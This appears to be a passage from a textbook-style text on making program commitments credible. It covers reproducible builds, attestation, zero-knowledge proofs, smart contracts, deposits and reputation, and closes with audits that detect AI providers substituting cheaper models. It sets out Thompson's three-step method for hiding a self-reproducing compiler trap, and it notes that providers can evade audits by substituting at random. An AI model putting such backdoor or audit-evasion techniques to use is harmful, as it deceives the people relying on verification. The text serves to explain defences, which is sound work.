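An operator can run exactly the file it received, and that program can still differ from the one Bill read. People usually write and read *source code*. A program called a *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, the instructions that a processor carries out. If Rose supplies source code and a binary, Bill needs evidence that the binary came from that source code.

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call a build process reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical binary in any environment. If Rose's build process is reproducible, Bill can compile her source code himself and compare the result with her binary. He can also rely on independent builders who publish their results. If the builders disagree, he might trust the result that more than half of them report, so an attacker would have to take over at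 least half of them to deceive him.

Most obstacles to reproducible builds are mundane. Many tools write the current date or a folder name into the binary, so two builds of the same source code differ even when nobody has tampered with either. Software projects have removed many of these differences. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) reports that 95.2% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system and 75.8% of those in Arch Linux were reproducible in November 2023.

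A reproducible build does not show that the compiler is honest. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a trap in a compiler without leaving any trace in source code:

1. Alter the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password that always works. The source code of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trap.
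2. Add a second alteration, which recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both alterations into the result. This is possible because the compiler is written in the language it translates and is used to compile its own new versions.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both alterations from the source code. The compiler's binary now puts them back whenever someone compiles the clean source.

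The trap depends on a program that can reproduce itself. Thompson builds one by storing a copy of the program's instructions as data, and Howard's self-recognising program uses the same technique.

A compiler of this kind could turn CliqueBot's source code into a program that always defects. Drexel and colleagues point out that in such attacks, independent builders who all use the compromised compiler would get identical results and notice nothing. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to run code from people one doesn't trust, and added that someone could hide a similar trap in the instructions built into a processor.

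*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents *diverse double-compiling* as a full defence against the attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the final binary is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect matches its source code. The two original compilers may generate different instructions, but the compiler produced in the first step should behave as the source code specifies, so it should produce the expected binary in the second step. Bill has to trust only that the trusted compiler does not contain the same trap.

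### Hardware attestation

A reproducible build shows which binary Rose's source code produces, but Bill also needs to know that her machine is running that binary. Many processors can provide evidence of this through a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a *measurement*, which is a digest of the program's initial code and data, and signs it with its own key. A digest is a short number calculated from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same number. Bill checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one he computed from his own build of Rose's source code.

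Bill has to trust the company that made the processor. *Kettle* (2026), which uses protected hardware to certify how a program was built, also excludes invasive physical attacks from the threats it covers. It adds that certification shows which code went into a program, not whether that code contains hidden traps. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that protected hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives. This is a problem for programs too long for Bill to understand, but not for CliqueBot, because he can see from its few lines what it will do.

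Attestation is often incomplete in practice. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 applications that use protected hardware. The developers of 88 had not published both the source code and a reference measurement to compare it with. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the measurement of only 10 of the other 27, and for three of those 10 they needed unpublished information from the developers. So for 91% of the applications, outsiders cannot tell from a signed measurement which source code is running. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility.

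Players can also certify a program without showing its source code. In the design of *Attestable Audit* (2026), a compiler runs inside protected hardware, which signs a statement that source code with a given digest produced a binary with a given measurement. That statement would be enough for a version of CliqueBot that compares digests instead of texts. Rose and Bill could confirm that they were running the same program while keeping it secret from everyone else.

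Even if the measurement is correct, Rose can still defect in two ways. She can ignore her program's output, unless the protected hardware carries out the action itself, for example because it holds the only key that can release her payment. She can also switch the machine off, which earns her 3 if Bill's program cooperates and a program that returns nothing counts as having defected. To prevent this, both players' actions have to take effect together or not at all.

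### Cryptographic proof of execution

A mathematical proof can replace trust in the processor's maker. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, run a compiler inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, a simulated processor that translates every step of a computation into equations. The virtual machine then produces a short proof that the equations have a solution, which shows that the computation was done as claimed. Checking the proof takes less time than repeating the computation, and the proof can keep the intermediate steps secret.

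Ron and Monperrus used this method to prove that a particular compiler had turned a particular source file into a particular output. It worked on all 252 of their test files, including 52 from two widely used cryptography libraries. The checks also detected every attempt to swap the compiler, alter the source code or the output, or reuse an old proof.

Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust that its cryptography is sound and that the virtual machine has no errors. The players also have to agree on a compiler beforehand, and the proof doesn't show that this compiler is free of Thompson's trap.

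Rose could use the same technique to prove that CliqueBot, given Bill's text, returned "cooperate". The proof would not force her to cooperate. But if the players had agreed that an action counts only if it comes with a valid proof, she could not pass off "defect" as her program's choice, though something would still have to enforce that agreement.

### Smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its rules. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, represent such a contract as a *cut* in the game tree. A player who deploys a contract removes some of their own later branches, but must leave at least one wherever they move. Choosing the cut is itself a move, so subgame perfection also applies to that choice.

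In the chain-store game, the incumbent could first deploy a contract that removes "accept", and the entrant would then stay out. The threat to fight would be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium because the incumbent would have no better action left after entry. In the override game, Rose would remove the branches where she replaces her program's action, which would restore the original program game.

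Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that when only one player has a contract, the outcome is the same as when that player commits first and the other replies. If both players have contracts, the first player's contract can respond to the second player's, so the first player can punish the second for deploying the wrong contract. Going first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player can always deploy a contract that removes none of their own moves.

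Contracts that respond to one another can make a game hard to analyse, and a threat will not deter Bill if he cannot work it out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for finding the equilibrium when there are two contracts and everyone sees all earlier moves. They prove that with an unlimited number of contracts the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method is known.

The players have to trust that enough of the computers maintaining the blockchain follow its rules and that the contract has no mistakes. The contract also binds Rose only in what it controls. It can pay out money she has placed in it, but it can't make her hand over a cap she keeps at home. The most it can do about the cap is hold a deposit that she loses if she breaks her promise.

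### The same text with different data

A program that takes instructions from elsewhere can change its behaviour while its text stays the same. Suppose Rose and Bill submit identical programs that defect if their texts differ and otherwise follow the instructions in a separate file. Rose's file contains an instruction to cooperate when Bill inspects it, and she changes the instruction afterwards. The texts still match, and she gains 1, just as she would from an override. Automatic updates and requests to a server that she controls create the same opportunity.

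Tennenholtz's model rules this out because programs receive only each other's texts. On real machines, someone has to check the other inputs too. A hardware measurement covers a program's initial code and data, so it may miss what the program loads later. Wilde and colleagues note that one of Intel's systems also has four measurement registers that can change while a program runs. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing AI models inside protected hardware, measures the model's numerical weights as well as its code and requires the system to keep nothing between uses. Bill could more simply submit a program that cooperates only with programs that read nothing except his program's text.

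### Deposits and checking afterwards

If nobody can take away Rose's ability to override, Bill has to rely on the expected fine. Rose can make the fine credible by paying a deposit in advance, so that she can't refuse to pay later. But the deposit has to be large if overrides are hard to detect. With a 1% chance of detection, she would have to deposit 100, or 50 times what mutual cooperation earns her, to make her promise to cooperate credible.

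In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), players who propose an agreement pay to set it up, and anyone who accepts and then breaks it compensates a partner who kept to it. Rose would keep her promise if she expected to pay compensation of 1 for breaking it, but that would not cover the 3 that Bill loses when she does. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) recommends that honest behaviour earn more than any alternative by at least some safety margin ε, because people may have reasons to cheat that the payoffs leave out. Rose's expected fine should then be at least 1 + ε.

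Detection is easy for some promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) define *ex post verifiable commitments* as promises whose violation others can detect by observing how the game was played. They suggest that almost any outside enforcement needs this property. Courts can enforce such promises through contracts, and a player who breaks one may lose their reputation. CliqueBot's clauses are verifiable in this sense, because anyone who has both texts and knows what Rose did can tell after the game whether she followed her program. A program that searches for proofs is also verifiable, since an observer can run it again on the same text. The probability of detection is then close to 1, so a fine only slightly larger than the gain from a violation is enough to deter it.

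Random choices are harder to check. One of the programs described earlier defects against a cooperator with probability just below 2/3. If Rose defects, Bill cannot tell whether she followed a random draw or chose to defect herself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose using public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss that neither player controls, so that everyone can see which action the draw requires.

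Their example also shows why detection is not enough. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or just make an announcement. They agree to play a "token game" first, in which they name their moves without making them, and then to carry out a lottery that depends on the moves they named. In one case, the lottery gives the first country 8 and the second −1 with probability 2/3, and the reverse with probability 1/3, for average payoffs of 5 and 2.

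The country that loses the draw is supposed to accept a payoff of −1. It could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part, because international outrage would then turn against its more aggressive rival. Everyone would see that it had broken the agreement, but only a penalty of at least 11 would deter it.

### Reputation

If Rose plays repeatedly, the loss of future cooperation can replace the fine. Suppose she meets a new partner in every round, and news of an override reaches all later partners with probability *d*. Once it does, nobody cooperates with her again, which costs her 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, this loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so she keeps her promise to cooperate if

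2*d*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

If news always gets out, the condition is δ ≥ 1/3, the same as for the strategy of defecting forever after a defection. If it gets out only 10% of the time, δ must be at least 5/6. For Rose to carry out a threat of Harm, the loss must outweigh a gain of 3, which requires δ ≥ 3/5 even if news always gets out.

As in the chain-store game, backward induction undermines this argument when everyone knows which round is last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that a small doubt can restore cooperation. Their model fits a case in which Rose has disclosed a program that plays tit for tat, and Bill chooses his own action in every round. Rose can override the program, but Bill thinks there is a 10% chance that she can't. The argument, with the payoffs from the cap story, runs as follows:

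1. If Rose overrides the program, Bill learns that she can. Both then defect in all remaining rounds, so she gets at most 3 now and nothing afterwards.
2. With *n* rounds left, Bill can cooperate until Rose first defects and then defect for ever. This earns him 2*n* if she can't override the program and at least −1 if she can, or at least 0.2*n* − 1 on average.
3. Rose can let the program run. Tit for tat never ends up more than 4 behind the other player, so her expected earnings also grow with the number of rounds left.
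4. With enough rounds left, letting the program run is worth more than 3, so she does not override it.

Kreps and colleagues derive a limit on how early cooperation can end. With these numbers, in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both players, they cooperate at least until roughly 50 rounds remain. This holds however long the game is, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they would cooperate for at least the first 940 or so. The limit is not tight, so cooperation may last longer.

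Bill's doubt has to be about whether Rose can override the program. If he knows that she can but thinks she may enjoy cooperating with a cooperator, both players still defect throughout, provided his own payoffs are common knowledge. Bill will defect in the last round, so Rose has no reason to cooperate then even if she enjoys mutual cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Doubts about the other player's preferences can support cooperation only if both players have them, and even then mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A small chance that the program binds Rose therefore supports cooperation better than a small chance that she enjoys it.

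Even if Bill knows that Rose can override her program, she may not be sure that he knows. She then still lets it run until near the end, hoping to deceive him. He acts as if he were deceived because he profits from her cooperation.

### Substituted AI models

Customers of AI services face the same problem when a company advertises one language model and answers some requests with a cheaper one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that testing a model's behaviour for safety cannot show that the company serves the expected version. Statistical tests can make substitution easier to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one that needs a single request per question, and tries it on models that a provider has compressed, retrained or replaced. It also cites evidence that providers can evade such audits by substituting models at random. *API-TAIL*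 (2026) presents a test for providers that divert only a fraction of requests. Honest providers also change a model's answers through undisclosed settings, but these mostly shift all the answers together. Substitution instead adds individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The test detects low rates of substitution with few requests and rarely flags honest providers. In the override game, such tests raise the probability of detection, so a smaller fine is enough. *Attestable Audits* uses protected hardware to let users check that an answer came from the model that the auditors tested.
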